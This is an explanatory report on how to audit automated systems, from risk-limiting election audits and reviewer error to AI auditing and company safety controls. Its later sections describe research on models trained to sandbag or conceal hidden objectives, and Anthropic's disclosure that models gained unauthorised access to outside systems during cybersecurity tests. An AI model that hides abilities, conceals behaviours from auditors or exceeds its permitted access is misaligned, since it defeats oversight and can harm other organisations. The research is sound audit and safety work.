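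Risk-weighted sampling gives a case a higher chance of selection if an error there would do more harm or seems more likely. An auditor of a social media platform might check one in ten of the election posts it removed and one in 1,000 of the shoe adverts. To estimate the total number of wrongful removals, the auditor then counts each wrongly removed election post in the sample as ten and each wrongly removed shoe advert as 1,000. This sampling method finds serious errors efficiently, but it makes the estimated overall error rate less certain because a single wrongly removed shoe advert can change it so much. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar method for elections, in which the chance of selecting a unit depends on how much error it could contain. The method has a good chance of finding at least one error if the result is wrong, but it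 does not limit the chance of certifying a wrong result.

Auditors usually learn more per case checked when they sample cases individually than when they sample whole bundles. Lindeman and Stark (2012) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* that 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts. In hiring, for example, applications for one vacancy probably go through the same filters and are therefore affected by the same faults, so an auditor learns more from 500 applications spread over many vacancies than from 500 for the same job.

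Auditors cannot estimate an error rate from complaints or from cases the auditee picks. If 200 rejected applicants complain and 150 turn out to be right, that does not show that the screen's error rate is 75%, because people with a good reason to complain are more likely to do so. The rate could still be high, since many wrongly rejected applicants never suspect an error. An employer that chooses 200 files for the auditor can choose ones it has already checked. In both situations, nobody knows how likely each case was to be selected, so nobody can use the selected cases to estimate the error rate for all cases. Such cases are still worth reading, because they can prove that errors occur. Lindeman and Stark allow auditors to add targeted cases to a random sample, but the auditor should keep the targeted cases out of the estimate.

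Outsiders also need a way to check that the selection was random. Election officials often roll dice in public to produce a starting number, or seed, and a published program turns the seed into a list of ballots. Anyone can rerun the program and get the same list. For a hiring screen, the auditor should obtain the complete, numbered list of decisions before anyone rolls the dice, because an employer that knew the selection in advance could alter those files. The auditor should also compare the length of the list with an independent count, such as the number of applications the vendor billed for.

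### Enough cases to find one error

Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong, and s the share of errors that a reviewer recognises. A randomly chosen case then produces a recognised error with probability ps. The probability that n cases produce none is (1 − ps)ⁿ. An auditor who wants to find at least one error with probability C sets this equal to 1 − C:

(1 − ps)ⁿ = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − ps).

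If 0.1% of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every error needs to check about 3,000 cases (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999) to have a 95% chance of finding one. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of errors needs to check about 4,300 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9993). At three minutes a case, checking 4,300 cases would take one person more than five weeks of full-time work.

| Error rate | Cases if reviewers recognise every error | Cases if they recognise 70% |
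|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 |
| 1% | 299 | 427 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 |

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so an auditor needs about as many cases for a system that made 100,000 decisions as for one that made ten million, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. A rule such as "check 1% of decisions" would require 1,000 cases for the first system and 100,000 for the second, with no good statistical reason for the difference.

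The formula also shows what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample, as it did for miles without a fatal accident. If reviewers read 2,995 cases and find no errors, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, provided the reviewers would have recognised every error. If they recognise only 70% of errors, the auditor can only say that the rate is below about 0.14%. The auditor should measure s, the share of errors that reviewers recognise, rather than assume it, because reviewers can't report the errors they missed.

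Finding one error takes far fewer cases than estimating the error rate. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires finding about 96 errors. If 0.1% of cases contain an error, reviewers need to check about 96,000 cases, even if they miss none of the errors.

### The ballot-polling test

Risk-limiting election audits have the clearest guarantee of any human audits of automated systems. Machines count the votes on paper ballots, and people then examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner actually won. Before the audit, officials set a risk limit, the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full hand count if the reported winner lost. The limit applies whatever caused the wrong result, including a bug or fraud.

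One common version, ballot polling, comes from *BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates. Suppose there are two candidates, the machines gave the winner a share w of 55%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors keep a running score, T:

1. Set T to 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random from all those cast.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply T by w ÷ 0.5, which is 1.1.
4. If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply T by (1 − w) ÷ 0.5, which is 0.9.
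5. If T has reached 1 ÷ 0.05, which is 20, stop and confirm the result. Otherwise draw another ballot.

A ballot with no valid vote leaves T unchanged. If there are more than two candidates, the auditors keep a separate score for each pair of winner and loser, as *RAIRE* (2019) explains.

T is a likelihood ratio, the probability of drawing these ballots if the winner has 55% of the vote divided by the probability of drawing them in a tie. In a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise T by 10% or lower it by 10%, so the average value of T over many audits stays at 1. T is never negative, so at most one audit in 20 can reach 20. If more did, the average would exceed 1. If the reported winner actually lost, T tends to fall, and the chance of reaching 20 is even smaller. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) gives the formal version of this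 argument, which holds even if auditors check T after every ballot. Repeatedly checking an ordinary significance test, by contrast, would raise the chance of confirming a wrong result.

This audit would end if the first 32 ballots were all for the winner. After 100 ballots that split 55 to 45, T is 1.65. After 600 that split 330 to 270, it is 20.2, and the auditors can stop. Ottoboni and colleagues give an approximate formula for the expected number of ballots, 2 ln(1/α) ÷ m², where α is the risk limit and m is the margin. For the margin of ten percentage points here, that is 2 × 3.0 ÷ 0.1², or about 600. A margin of five points needs about 2,400 ballots, and a margin of one point about 60,000. Because the number needed varies by chance, officials who want a 90% chance of finishing with their first sample need roughly two to four times the expected number.

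The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots people need to check. In the 2008 presidential election, California reported that Barack Obama had won 61.1% of 13.7 million ballots. Lindeman and Stark calculate that checking about 97 ballots could have confirmed this result at a 10% risk limit.

If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the auditors count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machines' result. The risk limit therefore describes how often the procedure would fail to correct a wrong result. People often misread it as the probability that a particular confirmed result is wrong. The Virginia Department of Elections' *Risk-limiting Audits*, for example, describes the audit of one 2021 contest as showing a 0.0026% chance that the outcome was inaccurate. (The same passage gives 99.743% confidence, which would correspond to 0.26%.) To calculate the probability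 that the outcome was wrong, the department would also have needed to know how likely a wrong outcome was before the audit.

Auditors can check fewer ballots if the voting system records how it read each one. In a "comparison" audit, a person reads each sampled paper ballot and compares it with the machine's record. With a 10% risk limit and no discrepancies, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires 4.8 ÷ m ballots, where m is the margin as a fraction. For a margin of one point, that is 480 ballots, compared with about 46,000 in ballot polling. If the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to the loser, the auditors must check many more ballots. A hiring screen usually records a decision for each applicant, so its auditor can also compare case by case.

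### Virginia's audit and the 2026 midterms

The Virginia Department of Elections' *November 2024 Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2025) covers two audits that used different methods in the same week. In the US Senate race, voters cast 4,523,576 ballots and the margin was 8.98 percentage points. Officials in 125 of the state's 133 localities retrieved 1,878 randomly chosen ballots, about 0.04% of the total, and met the 10% risk limit in the first round. The approximate formula gives an expected sample of 571 ballots for that margin. Virginia sampled more than three times as many, which made a second round unlikely.

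The other audit covered a House of Representatives race with a wider margin, 12.78 points. Officials compared hand counts of whole batches with the machines' totals. They drew only 19 batches, but some contained thousands of ballots, so people had to count 137,627 ballots, 73 times as many as in the Senate audit. They found discrepancies affecting 80 ballots, too few to change the result.

Very small margins remove most of the savings from sampling. In 2020, Georgia's machine count put Joe Biden 0.3 points ahead of Donald Trump. Ballot polling with a 5% risk limit would have needed about 670,000 ballots on average, and someone would have had to find each one in storage. Officials instead counted all of the roughly five million ballots by hand, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020).

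Several states ran such audits after the midterm elections of November 2026. Georgia announced a record 20, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). In Pennsylvania, ten state employees rolled dice to select batches from the governor's race, as described in the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit, which included a Senate race that Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points.

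Radcliffe (2026), in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, quotes critics who demanded a count of every ballot. With a 12-point margin, a full count would add very little evidence about who won. One critic also wanted officials to publish the chain-of-custody records, which is a better demand because a sample proves nothing if someone has replaced the ballots. Another wanted checks on voter eligibility, which a risk-limiting audit does not examine.

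Wyoming required a hand count of 5% of ballots in certain races, whatever the margin. A fixed percentage can mean checking far more ballots than necessary in a landslide and far too few in a close race. Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026) reports that one county found ten discrepancies, all caused by mistakes in the hand count. In Tarrant County, Texas, workers from both parties hand-counted about 95,000 ballots from a January runoff. KERA News' *Hand-counted audit of Senate runoff election draws scrutiny* (2026) reports that they found several human miscounts but no machine errors. When a person's result differs from a machine's, an auditor should recheck the case before blaming the machine.

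### What the guarantee depends on

An election audit compares the machine's count with an independent record, the paper ballots that voters marked themselves or had a chance to check after a printer marked them. Officials must also be able to show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Lindeman and Stark warn that without such evidence the audit "might be mere theater".

People must also agree on what each ballot means, under rules that officials write before the audit starts. In Kansas, auditors counted votes from people who had circled a candidate's name instead of filling in the oval. This caused discrepancies because the machines counted only filled ovals, while the auditors looked for the voter's intention. KSAL's *November Election Certified Following Audits* quotes the state's elections director as saying that the machines had worked exactly as designed. The audit changed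 fewer than 100 votes in three statewide races, in an election with 1.119 million voters.

Other automated systems seldom meet both conditions. In hiring, the application can serve as an independent record if the employer kept it. Reviewers can check whether an applicant met the stated requirements, but not how a rejected applicant would have performed. In content moderation, reviewers have written rules to apply, but the platform may have deleted the post or the conversation around it, and reasonable people disagree about whether a joke is harassment.

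Medicine sometimes has a better answer, since a biopsy can show whether a spot on a scan was cancer. But doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan looks suspicious. If a program wrongly clears a patient, the patient may not get a biopsy, and the records then won't show that the program missed a cancer.

An auditor of these systems can still sample at random and use the same arithmetic, but has to make a weaker claim. The election auditor can conclude that the right candidate won, while the hiring auditor may only be able to conclude that trained reviewers would overturn fewer than 1% of the screen's rejections. The hiring auditor also has no equivalent of the full hand count, because reviewers who reread all 100,000 applications would still have only their own opinion of each.

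### When reviewers disagree

If the right answer is a matter of opinion, the auditor needs to know how much reviewers agree. At least two people should label the same cases without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 rejections, and each decides that 50 were wrong. Both flag the same 20 cases, but each also flags 30 that the other accepts.

The reviewers gave the same label to 940 cases, so their raw agreement is 94%. That sounds good, but two people who each flagged 5% of cases at random would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

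(0.94 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = 0.37,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The counts show the problem more plainly: at least one reviewer flagged 80 cases, and they agreed on only a quarter of them. Kappa also depends on how common errors are, so two audits with the same kappa may not have equally reliable reviewers. An audit report should include the counts.

The disagreement may be large enough to affect the audit's conclusion. The error rate is 2% if only the 20 agreed cases are errors, and 8% if all 80 are. An auditor who allows at most 5% can't reach a conclusion until someone settles the 60 disputed cases.

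Written instructions with examples, tested first on a small batch of cases, prevent some disputes between reviewers. For the rest, a third reviewer or a panel can read the case and both reviewers' reasons, preferably without knowing who gave them or what the system decided. A majority vote is quicker, but the one person who knows the subject can be outvoted. Choosing reviewers with different interests also helps, as Tarrant County did with its two parties. A hiring audit could pair a recruiter with someone from a workers' organisation. Some cases will have no right answer under the criteria, and the auditor should report their number and whether counting them all as errors changes the conclusion.

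Once the panel has ruled, auditors can also use the overlap between the reviewers to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the panel upholds all 20 shared flags and 20 of each reviewer's other 30. Each reviewer then found 40 real errors, including half of those the other found. If each reviewer also found half of all the errors in the sample, there were about 80. Together they found 60, so both missed about 20, and the estimated error rate is 8%, not 6%. The true rate is probably higher, because errors that one reviewer finds hard to see are often hard for the other to see too.

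## How well human auditors find faults

Reviewers miss some errors, and automated systems make this more likely. The system's answer can sway the reviewer, and its errors may be so rare that the reviewer stops expecting any. Researchers have mostly studied these effects in doctors and volunteers, not in professional auditors, but an auditor who reads a hiring system's decisions one after another does similar work.

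### When the system's answer sways the reviewer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output and to discount information that contradicts it. Someone with this bias may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid failed, the students who had it responded correctly far less often than those who relied on the flight instruments alone.

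Wrong suggestions from automated systems can also mislead trained professionals, even very experienced ones. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

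More recent experiments found smaller effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians judged cases that the AI had got wrong. They were right 62% of the time on their own, 50% with the AI's advice, and 55% when the AI could decline to answer.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 assessments. The change corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of the total. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not comparable with the radiologists' figures, because the AI was right in many of the 560 assessments.

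In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people also made an identification before they saw the AI's advice. After seeing it, members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did so 3.9% of the time.

Part of the variation probably comes from how hard people try. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, experts did tasks from their own jobs, while several of the nine used paid online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checking an AI's labels corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. An audit form that requires one click to agree with the system but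 a written paragraph to disagree would therefore probably understate the error rate.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises another experiment, in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate whichever label it had. This is a further reason for reviewers to work without seeing each other's answers.

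### When faults are rare

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancers remained about as rare as usual. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer.

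The radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers in routine work than in the session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate in routine work as high as 30%. The cases were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. But the radiologists presumably knew the session was a test, which may also have made them more careful.

Laboratory experiments produce the same effect just by making targets rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that miss rates can rise from 10% to between 30% and 40%, and that professionals follow much the same pattern as novices. The leading explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target and give up searching sooner. Attention also matters. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis,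 Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, linked most misses to lapses of attention.

Rare errors may also lead auditors to flag too many decisions. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples of it. Someone who reads hundreds of sound rejections might similarly start to call borderline ones wrong. Auditors seldom get feedback because nobody has the correct answers, so rare errors could make their estimates too high or too low. Having reviewers periodically reread a few settled cases would show whether their standards have changed.

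### Blind auditing exercises

Reviewers spot wrong decisions more easily when they know what one looks like. Auditors of a language model may have to find a fault that nobody has described to them. Researchers can test how well auditors do this in a blind exercise, where one group plants a fault and another looks for it without knowing what it is.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams, three of which found the objective. This shows that people can uncover such a fault, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would. The result is compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%.

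A later exercise went worse for the auditors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team of three or four people five models. The builders had trained two of them to hide some of their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly labelled all three harmless ones as sandbagging. With broader access and another 80 person-hours, it classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

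The harmless models may explain much of the difference between the two results. The 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues had none, so a team lost nothing by being suspicious. Taylor and colleagues let the builders give harmless models odd habits that looked like evidence of sandbagging. Real auditors also have to tell faults from harmless oddities, because most systems they examine will have some. Taylor and colleagues' exercise was also harder than many real audits, because the builders were trying to fool the team. It had one team of auditors and few models, so it can't provide a reliable success rate either.

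### Why safety audits miss faults

Industrial accidents offer evidence from audits that people carried out for real. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for statements about what an audit could have done but did not, and found nine kinds of failure in four groups. The examples here apply those groups to an invented chemical plant with an emergency shutdown:

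| What went wrong | How it might look at the plant |
|---|---|
| Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was | They record a slow valve as a minor defect, although it is the last protection against a burst tank |
| A known problem got worse without adequate action | Three yearly reports mention the valve, but nobody notices that it is getting slower |
| People were confused about the audit's purpose and scope | Managers think the audit covered the shutdown system, while the auditors looked only at staff training |
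| Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork, or praised performance while missing a threat | They commend the written test procedure and never watch anyone close the valve |

Auditors have repeatedly made the mistake of checking documents instead of equipment. Allford notes in *The process safety audit* that investigators criticised auditing after both the 2005 disaster at Texas City in the United States and the fire at Buncefield in England later that year. The UK regulator criticised the Buncefield audits for checking whether a safety system existed, not whether people used it or whether it worked. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram did much the same when they checked that the recommendation settings existed.

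Auditors have practical reasons to check documents instead of testing equipment. A document is easy to obtain and quick to compare with a standard, while testing a valve by closing it may stop production. Auditees also know that auditors will ask for documents and can prepare them. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* (2011), a study of workplace safety audits, lists "paperwork for the sake of the audit" among the causes of audit failure, along with auditors who lack skill or independence, confusion about the criteria, and organisations that pursue a good audit score instead of a safe workplace.

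An audit that misses a fault can do harm beyond the money spent on it if managers then stop looking. Rae and Alexander's *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people confidence without good grounds. Auditors could reduce the risk by starting with the equipment and working back to the records. At the plant, they would choose a valve, watch it close, and then check whether the test log matches what they saw. With a hiring screen, they could choose a rejected applicant and trace every step that led to the rejection.

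Hutchinson and colleagues provide a good list of ways safety audits fail, but the accident reports they draw on can't show how often audits fail. Investigators write these reports after a disaster, when the warning signs are easier to recognise, and nobody writes a comparable report when an audit finds a corroded pipe in time.

### Software that helps auditors

Software can read more logs and send more test queries than any audit team, and an AI agent can also plan its own investigation. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such agents investigate 56 language models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country, and had been trained not to disclose it.

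The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned a target model, used any extra tool the researchers gave it, and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, which is a generous test because a human auditor would still have to check the other nine. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target model. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue.

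Some tools supplied good evidence but did not improve the result. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes hardly used a tool, could not separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion. Stronger models have since appeared, so the success rates are probably out of date. An audit team that buys software should still measure how many faults its members find with it, because a tool that scores well on its own may not help them find more.

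Different tools also miss different faults. One version of the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, a program that tests models in invented scenarios. This version identified models that defer too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent that only chatted. But it recognised a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agent. Overall, the agent with Petri's summaries did slightly worse, so a team that chose one tool by its average score would miss more of the faults that the other is better at finding.

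Errors that software can't detect are more dangerous when people review only the cases it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, assuming that some kinds of payment error never trigger a flag. If the AI caught every detectable error, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Combining the flags with ordinary review brought 25 there, even when the AI caught only 60% of detectable errors. The combination did better because only ordinary review can catch errors in unflagged cases, which is true well beyond SNAP. The figures themselves come from assumptions, not from real reviewers.

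Auditing software may also share a blind spot with the system it examines. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues tested "activation oracles", AI models that describe another model's internal states in words. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other. An auditor who checks a vendor's language model with a tool based on the same model could unknowingly have this problem.

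Software is weakest at replacing human judgment. An auditor reading a safety case has to decide whether the plan behind the evidence makes sense. *SoundnessBench* (2026) measures something close to this. AI models with ordinary instructions approved about 65% of the research proposals that experts considered unsound. Telling the models to be harsher cut this to about 15%, but their overall score rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%, so they must also have rejected many sound proposals.

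*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs of proposals that experienced researchers had scored. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error for each model was about 10 points, so even the best result was only just above chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

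Researchers first scored the proposals alone, and their estimated agreement was only 53%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 68% among the scores in which they had strong confidence, and reached the human figure of 77% only after Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs with similar scores. Experts are therefore better than the models at telling clearly good proposals from clearly bad ones, but may be little help when proposals are similar in quality. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

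*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) asks who audits the auditor when one AI model audits another. For now it has to be a person, who can run the auditing model on systems with known faults and read a random sample of the cases it passed. That person is also exposed to automation bias, and would do better to read the sample before seeing the model's verdicts.

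### Seeding known faults

The most direct way to find out how many errors reviewers miss is to plant some. Suppose an auditor mixes 50 rejections that are certainly wrong into 1,000 real ones, and the reviewers catch 35 of the 50, or 70%. If they also flag 14 of the real rejections and a panel confirms that all 14 are wrong, the best estimate is 14 ÷ 0.7, or 20 real errors. With only 50 planted cases, the true recognition rate could be from about 56% to 81%, which would mean 17 to 25 real errors. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, so someone who knows the system's actual mistakes should help design the planted ones.

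The Threat Image Projection system, used at airports, adds an image of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener it did so as soon as they detect the image. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection rates at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not.

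Planted faults can also keep reviewers alert. Becker and colleagues asked volunteers to search for two rare letters among similar ones, and added trials in which one of the two appeared much more often. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, but detection of the other did not change significantly (66.9% to 69.9%). If an auditor plants only errors about foreign qualifications, reviewers may get better at finding those but no better at noticing applicants the screen wrongly rejected over a career break.

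The two uses of planted faults conflict. In the hiring example, the 50 planted errors would raise the share of wrong rejections from 2% to almost 7%, so the reviewers would probably be more alert than usual. That helps the audit but would overstate how well the employer's own staff perform on an ordinary day. To measure ordinary vigilance, an auditor has to plant faults slowly, as Evans and colleagues did.

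### Second readers and first judgments

A second reader helps less if both readers tend to miss the same errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites laboratory work in which a second searcher tended to miss the target whenever the first did. Becker and colleagues call the evidence mixed because another study found that double reading reduced misses of rare targets.

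Chen and Howe compared two readers with a single reader who saw many planted targets, keeping the workload the same. Planted targets led to more correct detections but also more false alarms, and did not convincingly improve how well people told targets from harmless shapes. The experiments were small, and the participants were not radiologists. A false alarm in breast screening can lead to a frightening and unnecessary follow-up, but in an audit it may only mean that a panel reads one more file. Planting faults could therefore be worthwhile in an audit even if it isn't in a clinic.

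A second reader should be more useful if something differs from the first reading, such as the reader's training, the order of the cases or the information on the page, because readers with the same background, instructions and level of fatigue are more likely to miss the same error.

Judging a case before seeing the system's answer is a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is indirect. The pathologists, cadets and members of the public who answered first changed a right answer to a wrong one fairly rarely, while the radiologists who went badly wrong had the AI's suggestion beside the image. However, the experiments differed in their tasks and participants, so they can't show how much the order contributed. Recording the first answer has a more certain benefit, because an auditor who keeps both answers can see how often the system changed a reviewer's mind and whether the change was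 for the better. *Stuck on Suggestions* could count the 38 spoiled judgments only because the pathologists had recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's.

### Who should be on the team

Subject expertise reduces some errors, as the radiologists' results suggest, but experts can share assumptions. One reason to mix specialists is that they look for different things. A statistician may question the choice of braking tests, while a brake engineer may know that the track had unusually good grip. Discussion also catches simple mistakes. Some disagreements in the *TASTE* study arose because one researcher had misread a proposal. But a confident colleague can persuade the others to agree on a wrong answer, so the team should record each member's opinion before they talk.

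People who work with a system or live with its decisions often know about faults that specialists would not think to look for. *Weighing the pig never made it heavier* lists a lack of worker participation among the reasons safety audits fail. In the audit of Uber drivers' pay, by contrast, drivers helped choose the measures. Neither example shows how many extra faults participation reveals. The strongest argument for participation is that the information is often unavailable elsewhere. For example, a plant's night shift may know that everyone ignores an alarm that the maintenance log lists as working.

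## Auditing the company behind the system

A product test examines one version of a system under conditions the tester chose. It does not cover the company's decisions about whether to release that version, where to switch on its safeguards, or what to do when someone reports a fault. For example, a plant's alarm could pass every test even if the night shift ignores it.

Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping someone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first released models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. The filters could have done very well in tests throughout those eleven months and still not protected against misuse in those chats, because the company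 was not running them there.

### What an organisational audit examines

An auditor can start by finding out who has the authority to stop a release. A head of safety may be entitled to object to a launch but not to block it. The auditor needs to see the authority to block a launch in writing and, preferably, a case where someone used it. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's safety policy as setting up veto points for senior executives, the board and a separate trust when capabilities advance a great deal, but adds that the company can change the policy at any time. An auditor should therefore record which version applied to each release and check whether anyone relaxed a rule shortly before a launch that the rule would have blocked.

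Incident records show what the company learns from its failures, but only if they are complete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found these in August while assembling material for the evaluation group METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A request from outsiders had exposed the gap before they examined anything. Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing the incident list with customer complaints, repair logs and staff messages.

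Auditors distinguish between whether a company's written rules are good ("design effectiveness") and whether people follow them ("operating effectiveness"). *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, an American credit reporting company. Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it left known software weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

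Whether staff can speak freely is the hardest thing to examine, since an empty complaints register may mean that people are afraid to complain. An auditor can check what happened to people who gave warnings in the past, read the confidentiality terms in severance agreements, and interview former staff. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026. Robinson said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, and that the remedy had to include their culture as well as rules and laws. One departing employee's opinion is not an audit finding, but an auditor should want to talk to him because someone in that job would know how the company handled bad test results close to a launch.

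### Testing one control

Suppose the company that makes a hiring screen has the rule "no release without a passed safety review". The auditor first reads the rule to find out whether a new cut-off score counts as a release or only a new model does, what result counts as a pass, and whether a manager can grant an exception. If the rule covers only new models, an engineer could, without breaking it, raise the cut-off and halve the number of women who get through the screen. The rule would then be a badly designed control, even if everyone obeyed it.

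Next, the auditor needs a list of releases from the servers that install new versions, because the safety team's files include only the releases the team knew about. Suppose the servers recorded 240 releases last year and the safety team has 212 review files. The auditor looks at all 28 releases without a file. Seventeen changed only colours and wording, which the rule exempts. Managers approved eight as urgent repairs. Nobody can explain the other three, so the auditor records them as a finding.

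The auditor then draws 40 of the 212 files at random and traces each one through the records:

| Check | Evidence | Files that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Did approval come before release? | Time stamps from the review system and the servers | 2 |
| Did the company release the version it had reviewed? | A digital fingerprint of each version | 1 |
| Did the results meet the rule's limits? | The original test output, not the summary | 0 |
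| Was the reviewer independent of the release? | Staff records and the history of the code | 3 |
| Did engineers meet any conditions attached to the approval? | Later change records | 5 |

Two late approvals out of 40 is 5%, but the share among all 212 reviewed releases could be from about 1% to 16%. That is too uncertain if a single bad release could harm thousands of applicants, so the auditor should check every major release and sample only the minor ones. Tracing in the other direction, from failed reviews to the servers, can also show whether a rejected version went out anyway. Gomez and colleagues suggest a similar check of board minutes for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns or recorded dissent.

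Interviews can explain the exceptions. The auditor might separately ask a reviewer, an engineer and a manager what happens when a review is unfinished on launch day. If the manager says the launch waits but the reviewer says approval comes first and the paperwork later, the two late approvals look more like routine practice than a mistake. Questions about specific events, such as "When did you last refuse a release?", are probably more useful than asking whether the company takes safety seriously, because almost everyone will say it does.

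If all 212 reviews ended in a pass, the engineers may be careful, or the reviewers may feel unable to refuse. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to look for documented cases in which a safety framework halted or materially altered a release. If there are none, the auditor can test the reviewers. With the board's permission, the auditor prepares a version that the reviewers should reject because it passes women at 60% of the men's rate. The auditor submits it for review like any other version, but blocks it from being used on real applicants.

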